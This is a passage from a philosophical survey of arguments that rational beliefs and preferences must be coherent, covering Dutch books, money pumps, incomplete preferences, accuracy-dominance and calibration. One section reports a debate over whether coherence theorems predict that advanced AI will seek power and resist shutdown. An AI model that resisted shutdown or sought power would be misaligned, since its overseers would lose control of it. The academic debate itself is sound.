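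David Christensen tried to get around this by considering "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He argued that incoherent credences are defective in simple agents because they justify bets that are certain to lose money, and must therefore be defective in everyone. The encyclopedia objects that the defect lies in the combination of a simple agent's credences and preferences, so the same credences might be harmless in someone who wants other things.

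### Money pumps

Circular preferences can cost people money in a similar way. In 1955, Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described a Mr. S., who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. His department head charges him $25 for each swap until he is back at the post he started with.

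Such preferences can be natural. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar (A, B and C). A customer can't taste a difference of one lump, so she prefers the cup with less sugar when choosing between A and B or between B and C. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

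Suppose she is holding A. The café owner offers her C for A, then B for C, and she accepts both trades. He then offers her A for B plus five cents. She prefers A to B, so she pays, and now has the cup she started with and five cents less. The owner could keep repeating these trades.

The argument that her preferences are irrational needs these premises:

1. She acts on her preferences whenever someone offers her a trade, and if she prefers one cup to another, there is some small amount she would pay to get it.
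2. She cares about what she pays.
3. She can't rationally avoid the loss by looking ahead or by sticking to a plan.
4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
5. If some preferences would force a person to do something irrational in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

Gustafsson makes premise 2 nearly trivial by letting the payment be anything the agent cares about, such as time or comfort. The argument therefore applies even to people who are indifferent to money. Premise 4 is also hard to reject, since a person who values the payment has given it up for nothing.

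Premise 5 is more controversial. Gustafsson defends it by saying that there is no such thing as rational luck, so whether a person is rational can't depend on whom she happens to meet. He therefore does not claim that someone with circular preferences is likely to lose money in real life. But someone who thinks that coherence matters only as a means to her goals has no reason to accept the premise. If she will never meet the café owner, her preferences do not stop her from getting anything she wants.

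### Money pumps without a pump

One could also make Lewis's move here and argue that the trades only reveal an existing fault. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses an argument of this kind that Gustafsson published a year earlier. Suppose the café owner puts all three cups on the counter and lets the customer take one. Whichever she takes, she prefers another, so no choice satisfies her even though nobody is trying to take her money.

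Levy replies that someone's preferences between each pair of three options do not determine what they prefer when all three are available. He borrows John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice thinks staying at home would look cowardly if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. If he can choose any of the three, he may happily go to Rome, which would make him look cultured rather than cowardly.

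If an option counted as different whenever its alternatives were different, nobody's preferences would ever be circular. Maurice could say that staying at home like a coward is a different option from just staying at home, and the customer could say that having one lump when she might have had three is different from having one lump when she might have had two.

Gustafsson's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference between them. Maurice may care about cowardice, but he may not care merely that some other option was available. This seems sensible, but then we can't tell whether someone's preferences are circular until we know what it is rational to care about, which their own values don't settle.

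### Looking ahead

The café owner's original scheme works only on people who don't look ahead. Suppose the customer knows about all three offers from the start and reasons backwards from the last one. If she ever holds B, she will pay five cents to get A. Trading C for B would therefore leave her with A and five cents less. She prefers keeping C to that, so she would refuse the trade. This means that accepting the first trade will leave her with C, which she prefers to A, so she accepts it, keeps C and pays nothing.

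Gustafsson answers with a different sequence of offers. She again starts with A, and the offers stop as soon as she accepts one:

1. She can keep A if she pays five cents.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C.

If the third offer came, she would accept it, because she prefers C to A. The second offer therefore amounts to a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus five cents. She would rather have A minus five cents than B, so she pays. In this case, her foresight causes the loss, even though she knew she could keep A for free by refusing every offer.

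Gustafsson designed this sequence so that the customer only has to assume that she will be rational as long as she has been rational so far. At each step, the recommended choice is to accept the offer, which ends the game. This design avoids a possible objection to backward reasoning, that it asks too much because the customer has to trust herself to choose sensibly even after she has done something foolish.

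### Sticking to a plan

The customer could also resolve to refuse every offer and then do so, which would leave her with A and all her money. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Edward McClennen and others have defended it. But when the café owner offers her C, she will want it more than A, and Gustafsson asks how her resolution would help her then.

She might refuse C even though she prefers it to A. Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational, because her preferences already take account of everything she cares about. A defender could say that the plan as a whole is good for her, because without it she would end up with A minus five cents, which she likes less than A. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but it no longer applies at the last offer, when nobody is asking for five cents and her only alternative to A is C, which she prefers.

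This reply depends on judging each choice separately, looking only at the options that remain. Someone who thinks rationality applies to whole plans would not accept it, just as someone who thinks rationality applies to whole bodies of belief would not accept Littlejohn's defence of believing all hundred letters.

Alternatively, adopting the plan might change her preferences, so that she no longer wants C. That would protect her, but only because her preferences would no longer be circular, and Gustafsson reasonably counts this in favor of his view. He says something similar about plans that make it impossible for her to accept the later offers. Binding herself in this way is an extra option that the original problem did not give her, and the café owner could make it not worth using.

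Finally, she might care about keeping her resolutions, or about not being the sort of person who falls for this trick. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about these things for their own sake. By the last offer, her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and having adopted it does not alone give her a reason to follow it. He admits that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which places no limits on what people may want.

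This is a large concession, because many people value keeping their resolutions. A customer who does gets what she wants by refusing C, so the argument doesn't show what it was meant to show, that she fails by her own standards. Gustafsson can still call her irrational, but only by rejecting one of her values.

### When options cannot be compared

Everyone in the examples so far has had a definite preference between any two options, but people sometimes seem unable to compare things. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines a woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. She might have no preference between them, and adding a dollar to the egg would not give her one.

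Her attitude differs from indifference. If she were indifferent between two jars that each contain ten dollars, an extra dollar in either jar would settle her choice. When small improvements don't settle it, philosophers say that she has a preferential gap and that her preferences are incomplete.

Completeness is one of four axioms in a famous theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The others are:

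- transitivity;
- independence, which says that a preference between two options should survive if we mix each of them with the same chance of some third thing;
- continuity, which roughly says that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The theorem says that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can represent her as maximising expected utility, meaning that she gives each outcome a score and prefers whichever gamble has the highest average score. Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for each axiom, though he describes the one for continuity as only almost a money-pump argument. His arguments for the three axioms other than completeness all rely on completeness.

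A preferential gap might cost the woman money, but she can avoid the loss. She owns the egg, and a trader offers her the album for it. She has no preference either way, so she might accept. He then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. She has no preference here either, so she might accept again and end up a dollar poorer. But she could also refuse the second trade and keep the album, in which case the trader has gained nothing.

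Gustafsson therefore looks for a version that forces her to pay. He argues that if she did make both trades, her mistake must have been the first one, because by the second she could no longer keep the egg for free, and she did not prefer what she turned down. So she should never give up something for a later choice that might leave her with a worse version of it and can't leave her with anything she prefers. He then turns this caution against her. She has the egg, and the offers again stop as soon as she accepts one:

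1. She can keep the egg if she pays $1.
2. If she refuses, she can keep the egg if she pays $2.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap the egg for the album.
4. If she refuses again, she can swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she reached offer 4, she might accept or refuse. To avoid the risk of paying $1 for the album, she would therefore accept it for free at offer 3. At offer 2, she would then be choosing between the album and the egg minus $2, and she might pick either. To avoid the risk of paying $2, she pays $1 at offer 1 for an egg she already owned.

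### A policy for avoiding bad trades

Thornley suggests that the woman never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she swapped the egg for the album, she would not then accept the egg minus a dollar. This policy also works in Gustafsson's longer sequence, where she would not pay $2 for the egg after refusing to pay $1 for it, or pay $1 for the album after refusing it for free. She can therefore turn down offer 1 and be sure of ending up with either the egg or the album without paying anything.

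The policy never makes her act against a preference, as long as her preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. She would give up the egg for a later choice only if that choice included something she does not like less than the egg. Suppose the policy then ruled out one option, because she likes it less than the egg, and left her with another that she likes even less. By transitivity, she would like both less than the egg, so she would have foreseen this and kept the egg.

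The details of the policy matter. John Wentworth suggested that such an agent should trade only for things she strictly prefers to what she has. This would save her from losing a dollar on the egg. But suppose someone offers her the album for the egg, and will then offer her the egg plus a dollar for the album. Under Wentworth's policy, she would refuse the first trade and miss a free dollar.

Gustafsson discusses a similar approach, on which people stick to a plan unless they prefer not to. He objects that if the woman does not prefer keeping to the plan, it would not be irrational for her to abandon it. Once she has given up the egg, it is a sunk cost, and having had it should not affect what she does next. This may be right, but it does not show that following the policy would be irrational. She has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she has to choose on some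 other basis, and what she has already turned down seems at least as sensible a basis as a coin toss.

### Thornley and his critics

Thornley was writing about predictions of how advanced AI will behave. Some AI safety researchers had argued that "coherence theorems" show that any agent who does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose dominated options. They expected advanced AI systems to avoid such choices and therefore to maximise expected utility, which might lead the systems to seek power and resist shutdown.

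Thornley replies that no theorem proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern dominated options. Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain credences rather than preferences. By the complete class theorem, a policy for acting on observations avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, but the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on premises that one can reject.

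Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Thornley had criticised, responded that an exploiter could use preferential gaps to complete a cycle, since an agent with no preference between two things won't object to swapping them. Thornley's policy blocks this because an agent following it would refuse the last swap. Yudkowsky also asked for an example of an agent who is incoherent but never dominated, and compared Thornley's argument to pointing out that nobody can exploit a rock. But unlike a rock, which avoids bad trades only because it has no preferences, the woman with the egg has many preferences and acts on all of them.

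Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, thought completeness was a reasonable assumption and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system that violates it without seeming very stupid. This is a fair challenge to a prediction about AI, but it has less force against the philosophical claim, because a person who can't rank the egg and the album doesn't seem stupid.

Charlie Steiner raised the best objection, that an agent who follows the policy may look exactly like one with complete preferences. If the woman trades the egg for the album and then refuses to trade back for the egg minus a dollar, an observer might conclude that she valued the egg and the album equally all along. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that her refusal doesn't show what she would choose if someone offered her the album or the egg minus a dollar with no earlier trades, and in that case she might well take the egg.

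One might object that adopting the policy just changes the agent's preferences, in which case Gustafsson could again say that the original preferences were the problem. Thornley answers that it depends on what a preference is. If preferring the album only means reliably choosing it, the policy does give her a new preference. But she acquires it only when a particular series of trades requires it, and she can leave every other gap as it was. An agent who fills in her preferences this way may behave quite differently from one who has ranked everything in advance.

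## The argument that incoherent beliefs are needlessly inaccurate

Dutch book and money pump arguments try to show a fault in people's attitudes through their choices, so whether there is a fault depends on what those people want. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, the philosopher James Joyce (1998) tried to defend probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the probability axioms, without appealing to bets or desires. He agreed with Ramsey that the underlying fault is valuing the same prospect in two ways, but that is a fault in someone's valuations. Joyce thought that if something is wrong with Ravi's credences about rain, we should be able to say what is wrong with them as opinions about the weather.

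Joyce's answer was that incoherent beliefs are less accurate than they need to be. He treats a credence as an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone guessing how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten at-bats wants the exact number, but someone estimating it only wants to be close, and might sensibly say 3.27 although nobody can get 3.27 hits. Similarly, a credence of 0.6 in rain is certain to miss the truth value, so it is judged by how close it comes.

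### Ravi's forecast

If it rains, Ravi's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain are off by 0.4 and 0.6, for a total squared error of 0.52. If it stays dry, the two errors swap and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would each be off by 0.5, for a total of 0.50 in either case. He could therefore be sure of a slightly lower total error without knowing anything about the weather. When one set of credences is more accurate than another however the world turns out, philosophers say that it *dominates* the other.

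We can see why by plotting Ravi's credence in rain on one axis and his credence in no rain on the other. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and at (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between these points. Ravi is off the line, at (0.6, 0.6). The nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5), and the shortest route there meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, his squared distance from either end is the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that end, which is 0.50, plus his squared distance from the line, which is 0.02. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) would therefore reduce his squared distance from the truth by 0.02, whether or not it rains.

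Credences that sum to less than 1 have the same problem. In Joyce's example, someone has credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would be more accurate whether the claim is true or false. With three possibilities, the coherent credences form a triangle instead of a line. In general, coherent credences are weighted averages of the possible assignments of truth values, and for any point outside the region they form, the nearest point inside is closer to every one of those assignments.

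However, most coherent credences would not have been certain to improve Ravi's accuracy. The only coherent pairs that dominate his have a credence in rain between about 0.49 and 0.51. With a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain, his error would have been 0.02 if it rained but 1.62 if it did not.

### Why the measure of accuracy matters

If we measured accuracy by absolute error instead of squared error, Ravi's total would be 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and the total for 0.5 and 0.5 would also be 1. Any pair with a total below 1 in wet weather has a total above 1 in dry weather, so no other pair would dominate his, and the complaint against him would no longer apply.

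The argument therefore needs a reason to prefer some measures to others. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) considers scoring rules that assign a penalty to each combination of a credence and a truth value. A scoring rule is *proper* if a person with credence *p* in a claim, who uses *p* to calculate her expected penalty, always expects a lower penalty from *p* than from any other number.

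Squared error is proper. A woman with credence 0.6 in rain expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 if she announces 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.35² + 0.4 × 0.65² = 0.2425 if she announces 0.65. In general, someone with credence *p* who announces *x* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)², which is lowest when *x* = *p*. Under absolute error, which is improper, the woman would have an incentive to exaggerate. She would expect a penalty of 0.48 from announcing her real credence, 0.47 from announcing 0.65 and only 0.40 from announcing that rain is certain.

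Predd and colleagues proved the following for any finite list of claims and any continuous proper rule, with the penalties added up over the claims:

- If a person's credences are incoherent, some coherent credences would have a lower total penalty however the world turned out.
- If her credences are coherent, no other credences would do at least as well however the world turned out.

Joyce had proved a version of the first result in 1998, starting from six conditions on measures of accuracy. One is that moving a single credence closer to the truth always improves accuracy. He later admitted in *Accuracy and Coherence* that he had not justified all of these conditions well and that they were stronger than he needed. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the result does not require the total penalty for inaccuracy to be the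 sum of the penalties for each claim.

### Caring about accuracy

To criticize Ravi using the theorem, we have to add that accuracy is what matters in a credence, that a proper rule measures accuracy, and that having dominated credences is irrational. None of this involves money. But accuracy sounds like one more goal, and Ravi could say that he doesn't have that goal.

Joyce assumes that an epistemically rational person must strive for accurate credences, just as she must strive for true beliefs. In a footnote, he lists three views about why people must strive for true beliefs, and says that his argument works with any of them. For Ravi, the choice makes a difference:

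- It might simply be an obligation on all believers. In that case, the argument starts from a categorical requirement, and Ravi will want to know where it comes from.
- It might be part of what belief is, so that nobody could believe something without counting the belief a success only if it is true. Ravi would then have to admit that his credences fall short, but he might not mind. A chess player can know that she has lost without caring.
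- It might come from our practice of evaluating beliefs, in which words like "justified" only apply to people who count true beliefs as successes. Ravi might then be outside the practice altogether.

In the later paper, Joyce says that scoring rules are tools other people can use to evaluate someone's credences, and that believers do not choose their credences to get a good score. On this reading, Ravi's credences are defective whether or not he cares, like the stranger's off-key humming. He can still ask why he should correct them, and an improvement of 0.02 may not matter to him.

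As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even people who deny that accuracy is the only fundamental virtue of credences can agree that *if* it is, credences should be coherent. Williams, in *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief*, thinks that Joyce's argument offers a plausible way to explain the value of consistency by the value of true belief. The explanation works for anyone who wants the truth for its own sake, including people who never bet. But it makes coherence valuable because of what it does for accuracy, and an instrumentalist could agree with that.

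### A mirror image

In *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?*, Alan Hájek objects that four well-known arguments for coherence, including the Dutch book and accuracy arguments, are invalid as they stand. Each begins with a theorem that if a person's credences are incoherent, there is something that reflects badly on her rationality, and concludes that rationality requires coherence. But Hájek thinks each theorem has a mirror image that seems to favour incoherence. For the Dutch book argument, the mirror image involves the generous bookmaker who guarantees Ravi a profit.

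The accuracy argument must also show that no other credences dominate coherent ones. If every set of credences were dominated, that would be no special fault in Ravi's. Joyce conceded that he had not adequately defended this claim in 1998, and it is false under some measures of inaccuracy. Suppose a woman about to roll a fair die has credence 1/6 in each face. Whichever face comes up, her absolute errors are 5/6 for that face and 1/6 for each of the other five, for a total of 10/6. If she had credence 0 in every face, her total would be only 1. She would be sure to improve her score by becoming certain, of each face, that it won't come up, although she knows that one of them will.

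Squared error reverses the result, giving her a penalty of about 0.83 for the sensible credences and 1 for the absurd ones. The second half of the theorem rules out mirror images of this kind for every proper rule it covers. The defender of coherence then has to explain why the rule must be proper.

Joyce argues in two steps that accuracy should be measured with a proper rule. First, any coherent credences could be reasonable for someone, such as a person who knows the exact chances and has no other relevant information. Second, a reasonable person should not expect some other credences to be more accurate than her own, which would be rather like thinking "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." So under a good measure of accuracy, no coherent person would expect other credences to be more accurate than her own, and only proper rules meet that condition.

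Alexander Pruss, developing a point of John Norton's, replies that this unfairly favors coherence. Proper scoring rules ensure that coherent people expect their own credences to do best, but they don't ensure the same for incoherent people. Pruss also has a method for basing decisions on certain incoherent credences that avoids all Dutch books. He concludes that the accuracy arguments provide some evidence for probabilism, but not very much.

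This seems fair if the opponent has a worked-out rival to probability theory, but Ravi doesn't have one. If he accepts that all coherent credences can be reasonable, and that reasonable people shouldn't expect any particular alternative to be more accurate, the argument applies to him.

### Which possibilities count

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism" points out that anyone who satisfies the axioms must be certain of every logical truth. This is hard to accept as a requirement on people. Earlier, a credence of 0.5 seemed reasonable for the long formula that is either a logical truth or a contradiction. The squared error of that credence is certain to be 0.25. If the formula is a logical truth, a credence of 1 would have no error in any possible world, and if it is a contradiction, a credence of 0 would have none, so 0.5 is dominated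 either way. But someone who can't prove or refute the formula doesn't know which credence would be better, and if she picks the wrong one, her error will be 1. Ravi can find more accurate credences with a little arithmetic, but she may need a proof that nobody could complete.

Even if coherence is an ideal that people are not to blame for falling short of, Dethier finds a further problem in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*. The argument assumes that we measure accuracy only in worlds that obey classical logic, so that no contradiction is ever true. The obvious justification is that other worlds are impossible. But, to use an example from Mahtani's *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, philosophers usually hold that it is also impossible for George Orwell not to be Eric Blair, since they are the same man. If we exclude every impossible world, rationality will require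 people to be certain that Orwell is Blair, even if they have never heard of Blair.

Dethier argues that concern for truth alone cannot justify excluding one kind of impossibility but not the other. We can distinguish them by appealing to evidence, because people need evidence to find out who Orwell was and presumably don't need it to learn logic. That would save the argument, but accuracy would no longer be the only value it relies on.

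The argument's conclusion also depends on the choice of logic. *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012) generalises Joyce's argument to other logics, where it implies that rational credences should be weighted averages of the truth-value assignments the logic allows. If dialetheists are right that a sentence and its negation can both be true, full confidence in both might be perfectly accurate.

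Dethier notes that Richard Pettigrew defends a version of coherence that depends on which possibilities are open to the person. Under this version, the woman with the long formula wouldn't count as incoherent before she works out the answer, but Ravi would, because he knows that exactly one of his two claims is true. If he thought that they might both be true or both be false, no other credences would be guaranteed to be more accurate than his 0.6 and 0.6. Pettigrew's version is much easier to satisfy, but it makes coherence partly relative to the believer, since the same credences could be coherent in one person and incoherent in another.

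Mahtani thinks that the need to make such choices defeats the whole argument. One set of credences could be "guaranteed" to be more accurate than another in every metaphysically possible world, in every world that is possible for all the person knows, or only in worlds where she has her actual credences. Or it could be more accurate whatever the non-logical words in the sentences mean, so that "George Orwell" might refer to Barack Obama. Different readings condemn different people, and Mahtani rejects each way of dealing with this:

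- We could call people irrational if their credences are dominated on any reading. But one reading considers only the actual world, where anyone who isn't omniscient could do better, so nearly everyone would be irrational.
- We could require that they be dominated on every possible reading, but then nobody would be irrational.
- We could give "irrational" a different sense for each reading, but this would drain the word of meaning.
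- We could select the reading that condemns only people who already seem irrational. But then we could not use the argument to convince anyone who disagreed about who they are.

This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to derive the full set of axioms from accuracy, because the readings give different results for logical truths and for Orwell. It does less to defend Ravi's credences. "It will rain" and "It will not rain" differ only by the word "not", so on each of the readings just described, exactly one of them is true and his credences are dominated. A reading that included worlds where it both rains and doesn't could avoid this result, but Ravi has no reason to take those worlds seriously.

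### Avoiding inconsistency and being consistent

Suppose Ravi accepts that his credences are defective and asks what to do about it. Daoust (2020) argues in *Consistency, Obligations, and Accuracy-Dominance Vindications* that dominance supports the claim that people ought not to be inconsistent, but not necessarily the stronger claim that they ought to be consistent.

He mostly discusses full beliefs, for which the argument is simpler. Suppose a true belief scores 1 and a false one scores −2. Someone who believes both that it will rain and that it won't is certain to score −1, whereas she would score 0 if she had no opinion. She therefore has a reason to avoid that pair of beliefs. But the same reasoning doesn't favor every consistent alternative, because if she believed only that it would rain and it stayed dry, she would score −2.

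Daoust compares this to choosing a drink. A conclusive reason not to drink gin is not a reason to drink just anything else, such as petrol. So he can agree with Kolodny that consistency by itself is no reason to hold a set of beliefs, since they may all be false, and still hold that something is wrong with inconsistent beliefs.

The historian with her 300 claims thinks each of her beliefs, including the belief that the book contains an error, is at least 95% likely to be true. Under the same scoring, each belief therefore has an expected score of at least 0.95 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.85, and she would expect to do worse by dropping any of them. If another set of opinions on these claims beat hers in every possible case, she would expect it to do better, but she expects none to. Dominance therefore counts against believing a claim and its negation, but not against her much larger inconsistent set.

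One could object to Daoust that being consistent is itself a single option, made up of all the consistent ones, and that anyone who ought not to be inconsistent ought to take it. He replies that this grouping hides the differences Kolodny points to, though he admits that "a reason to be consistent" is ambiguous. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for what Ravi should do. He would become coherent if he moved to 0.99 and 0.01, but in dry weather this would raise his error from 0.52 to 1.96. Moving to 0.55 and 0.55 would reduce his error to 0.505 whatever the weather, even though he would still be incoherent.

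Ravi also should not always choose credences that dominate his present ones. If he knows that the chance of rain is 60%, the sensible credences are 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, which would give him an error of 0.32 if it rained and 0.72 if it did not. These are riskier than 0.5 and 0.5, but they fit what he knows. Ravi can discover by arithmetic alone that he should change something, but he has to look at the evidence about the weather to find out which number to change.

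## Whether a rational agent must be well calibrated

Suppose Ravi has coherent credences based on the evidence, and every day for a year he estimates the chance of rain. He then finds that it rained on only half of the days when he gave it a 70% chance. He clearly overestimated how often it would rain on those days, but it doesn't follow that he was irrational. Nor does good calibration require much knowledge, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster may know very little.

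### Calibration without knowledge

Suppose it rains on half the days in a town. Ada forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day, so she is perfectly calibrated. Each of her forecasts misses by 0.5, which gives her an average Brier score of 0.25. Ben forecasts 90% on half the days and 10% on the others. It rains on 80% of his 90% days and on 20% of his 10% days, so he is miscalibrated. But his average score on the 90% days is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17, and it is the same on the 10% days. Ben is therefore more accurate than Ada.

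Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain cases like this by treating a forecaster as someone who sorts days into bins and labels each bin with a probability of rain. The calibration score measures how wrong the labels are by taking the squared gap between each bin's label and the frequency of rain in that bin, averaged over all the days. The refinement score measures how mixed the bins are by averaging their variances over all the days. A bin in which it rains with frequency *f* has a variance of *f*(1 − *f*), which is 0 if its days are all wet or all dry, and 0.25 if half are wet. The two scores add up to the Brier score.

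| Forecaster | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Ben's mistake is easy to correct. Anyone who has seen his record can read his 90% as 80% and his 10% as 20%, which lowers his score to 0.16. Ada is already calibrated, so relabelling can't improve her score. Foster and Hart prove that we can also correct Ben during the year, by replacing each day's forecast with the frequency of rain so far on the days when he made that same forecast. In the long run, this lowers his Brier score by at least his calibration score, whatever the weather.

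A forecaster's expertise shows in how she sorts days into bins. Suppose rain usually comes in spells of exactly two days. Someone who notices this can separate the days after a first wet day, when rain is 90% likely, from the days after a second, when it is 10% likely. The variance in each bin is 0.09. Ada puts both kinds of day in the same bin.

Calibration requires no expertise. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a weather forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still guarantee that her forecasts will be as close to perfectly calibrated as she likes in the long run. Her method has to be partly random. Otherwise it could in principle rain whenever she forecast less than 50% and stay dry whenever she forecast 50% or more, and she would be badly miscalibrated. Foster and Hart conclude that we should judge experts by their Brier scores, because anybody can pass a calibration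 test.

Foster and Hart still think calibration is useful. A forecaster who relied only on Foster and Vohra's method would have to ignore whatever she knew, but Foster and Hart describe another randomised procedure that starts from an expert's forecasts and makes them calibrated without worsening their refinement. A forecaster can therefore have both expertise and calibration in the long run. However, both procedures only choose which numbers to announce, and a person could follow them without believing the numbers.

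### From calibration to the probability axioms

If calibration is a good thing in a set of credences, it might explain why credences should be coherent. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, distinguishes whether an attitude is reasonable from whether later events vindicate it. Deciding to spend the evening at a play may be reasonable, given the reviews, even if the performance turns out to be dreadful. But a decision is unreasonable if we can tell in advance that nothing could vindicate it. He argues as follows:

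1. Judgements of probability aim to be reliable guides to actual frequencies, so calibration is what vindicates them.
2. Credences are unreasonable if they could not possibly be calibrated.
3. Credences can come as close as we like to calibration if and only if they obey the probability axioms.
4. Incoherent credences are therefore unreasonable.

The third step uses "can" in a special sense. Mahtani, in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, gives the example of someone with credence 1/4 that a particular playing card is a diamond. If this is her only claim, the frequency of true claims is either 0 or 1, so she can't be calibrated. Van Fraassen therefore asks whether she could be calibrated if we added similar claims in which she had the same credence, such as claims about the other 51 cards. She could, because a quarter of the cards are diamonds.

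Ravi's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain fail this test. However many similar days we add, the proportions of wet and dry days sum to 1, while his credences sum to 1.2, so at least one credence must differ from the corresponding proportion by 0.1 or more. If his credences were 0.6 and 0.4, both would exactly match the proportions in a set of ten days with rain on six.

People can easily become incoherent by using different frequencies for different questions. Van Fraassen imagines being in Toronto on a cold, overcast December day. He reads in an almanac that one day in five has some precipitation, so he gives precipitation a probability of 1/5. Then he looks out of the window and gives snow a probability of 1/3. Each number has a sensible source, but snow is a kind of precipitation, so it can't be more likely than precipitation.

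This argument assumes that forecasters aim for calibration, but not that they want to win or keep anything. Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, objects that, in the short run, aiming for calibration gives people a reason to hide what they know. Suppose a doctor knows that exactly 40 of her 100 patients have a certain illness. After examining them, she has a credence of 0.7 that each of 50 patients is ill and 0.1 for each of the others. If she announces 40% for everyone, she is certain to be perfectly calibrated. If she announces her real credences, she will probably be slightly miscalibrated, because she doesn't know exactly how many patients in each group are ill. But she expects a Brier score of 0.15 from her real credences and 0.24 from announcing 40%, so she would announce her real credences if she cared about accuracy.

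Van Fraassen could reply that he only asks whether calibration is possible and doesn't tell anyone to maximise it. He also recognises that good forecasts must be informative, and compares calibration to truth, which is only one of the things we want from a scientific theory. But the possibility of calibration matters only if calibration is worth having, and the doctor's perfect calibration would be worth very little. *Calibration* (Weirich 2009) defends a related argument from Abner Shimony, on which an agent aims for credences that match estimates of objective probabilities. Those estimates obey the axioms, so credences must too. This version gives the doctor no reason to announce 40%, but it assumes that there are objective probabilities for her to estimate.

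Michael Caie objects, as Mahtani explains it, that by van Fraassen's test, people can be irrational when they have done nothing wrong. Consider the sentence "Annie's credence in this sentence is below 0.5." If her credence is below 0.5, the sentence is true, and so is every similar sentence we might add, so the frequency of truths is 1. If her credence is 0.5 or more, they are all false and the frequency is 0. Whatever her credence is, she can't get close to calibration, so she fails the test. Yet the sentence is not paradoxical, and Annie can have a coherent credence in it.

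Mahtani suggests asking instead whether the same credences could be calibrated if they belonged to somebody else. Caie replied that this would save the argument, but that it is hard to see why this would matter unless calibration is a goal. If it is, Caie thinks Annie should get as close to it as she can, which may require incoherence. For example, a credence of 0.5 in the sentence would make it false, so the best credence in its negation would be 1, and her two credences would sum to 1.5. Such sentences are rare, but they show that calibration and coherence can conflict when a person's credences affect what is true.

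Calibration can also help the accuracy argument, which needed a reason to measure accuracy with a proper scoring rule. In *Consequences of Calibration*, Williams and Pettigrew (2023) propose a test for measures of accuracy. Roughly, if six of ten claims are true and a person has the same credence in all ten, she should be most accurate when that credence is 0.6. Absolute error fails because it makes a credence of 1 the most accurate. Williams and Pettigrew prove that any continuous measure that passes and adds up over claims is proper. They state the test without mentioning coherence, so it may avoid Pruss's complaint that proper rules favour coherent people from the start.

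### A forecaster who cannot doubt herself

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid considers a forecaster who makes a forecast each day and learns the outcome before making the next. He proves that if she is coherent, she must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. For instance, she must be certain that it will rain on about 30% of the days when she gives it a 30% chance. The result applies to any endless series of days that she picks using only what she knows the day before.

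Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. On 80 of the first 100 days, the maximum is higher than the temperature she named. An outsider would conclude that she guesses too low. But she knew her earlier results each time, and she would have named a higher temperature if she had thought she was guessing too low. The probability axioms therefore require her to treat the results as independent, like tosses of a fair coin. A fair coin lands heads at least 80 times in 100 less than once in a billion tries, yet she must attribute her record to luck and still give the next maximum an even chance of exceeding the temperature she names.

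Dawid argues that it would be incoherent for a forecaster to recalibrate her probabilities to match her record. If it has rained on only 20% of the days when she said 30%, she could say 20% the next time she is inclined to say 30%. But she would then be giving two probabilities to the same event on the same information. Her record can't be a new reason to revise the 30%, since she already knew her record when she arrived at 30%.

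Dawid calls this a paradox. Coherence seems to be a minimal standard of rationality, but it requires even forecasters with terrible records to be certain that they are well calibrated. As far as anyone can tell from finite records, forecasters are rarely well calibrated, and no realistic forecaster would be very sure that she was.

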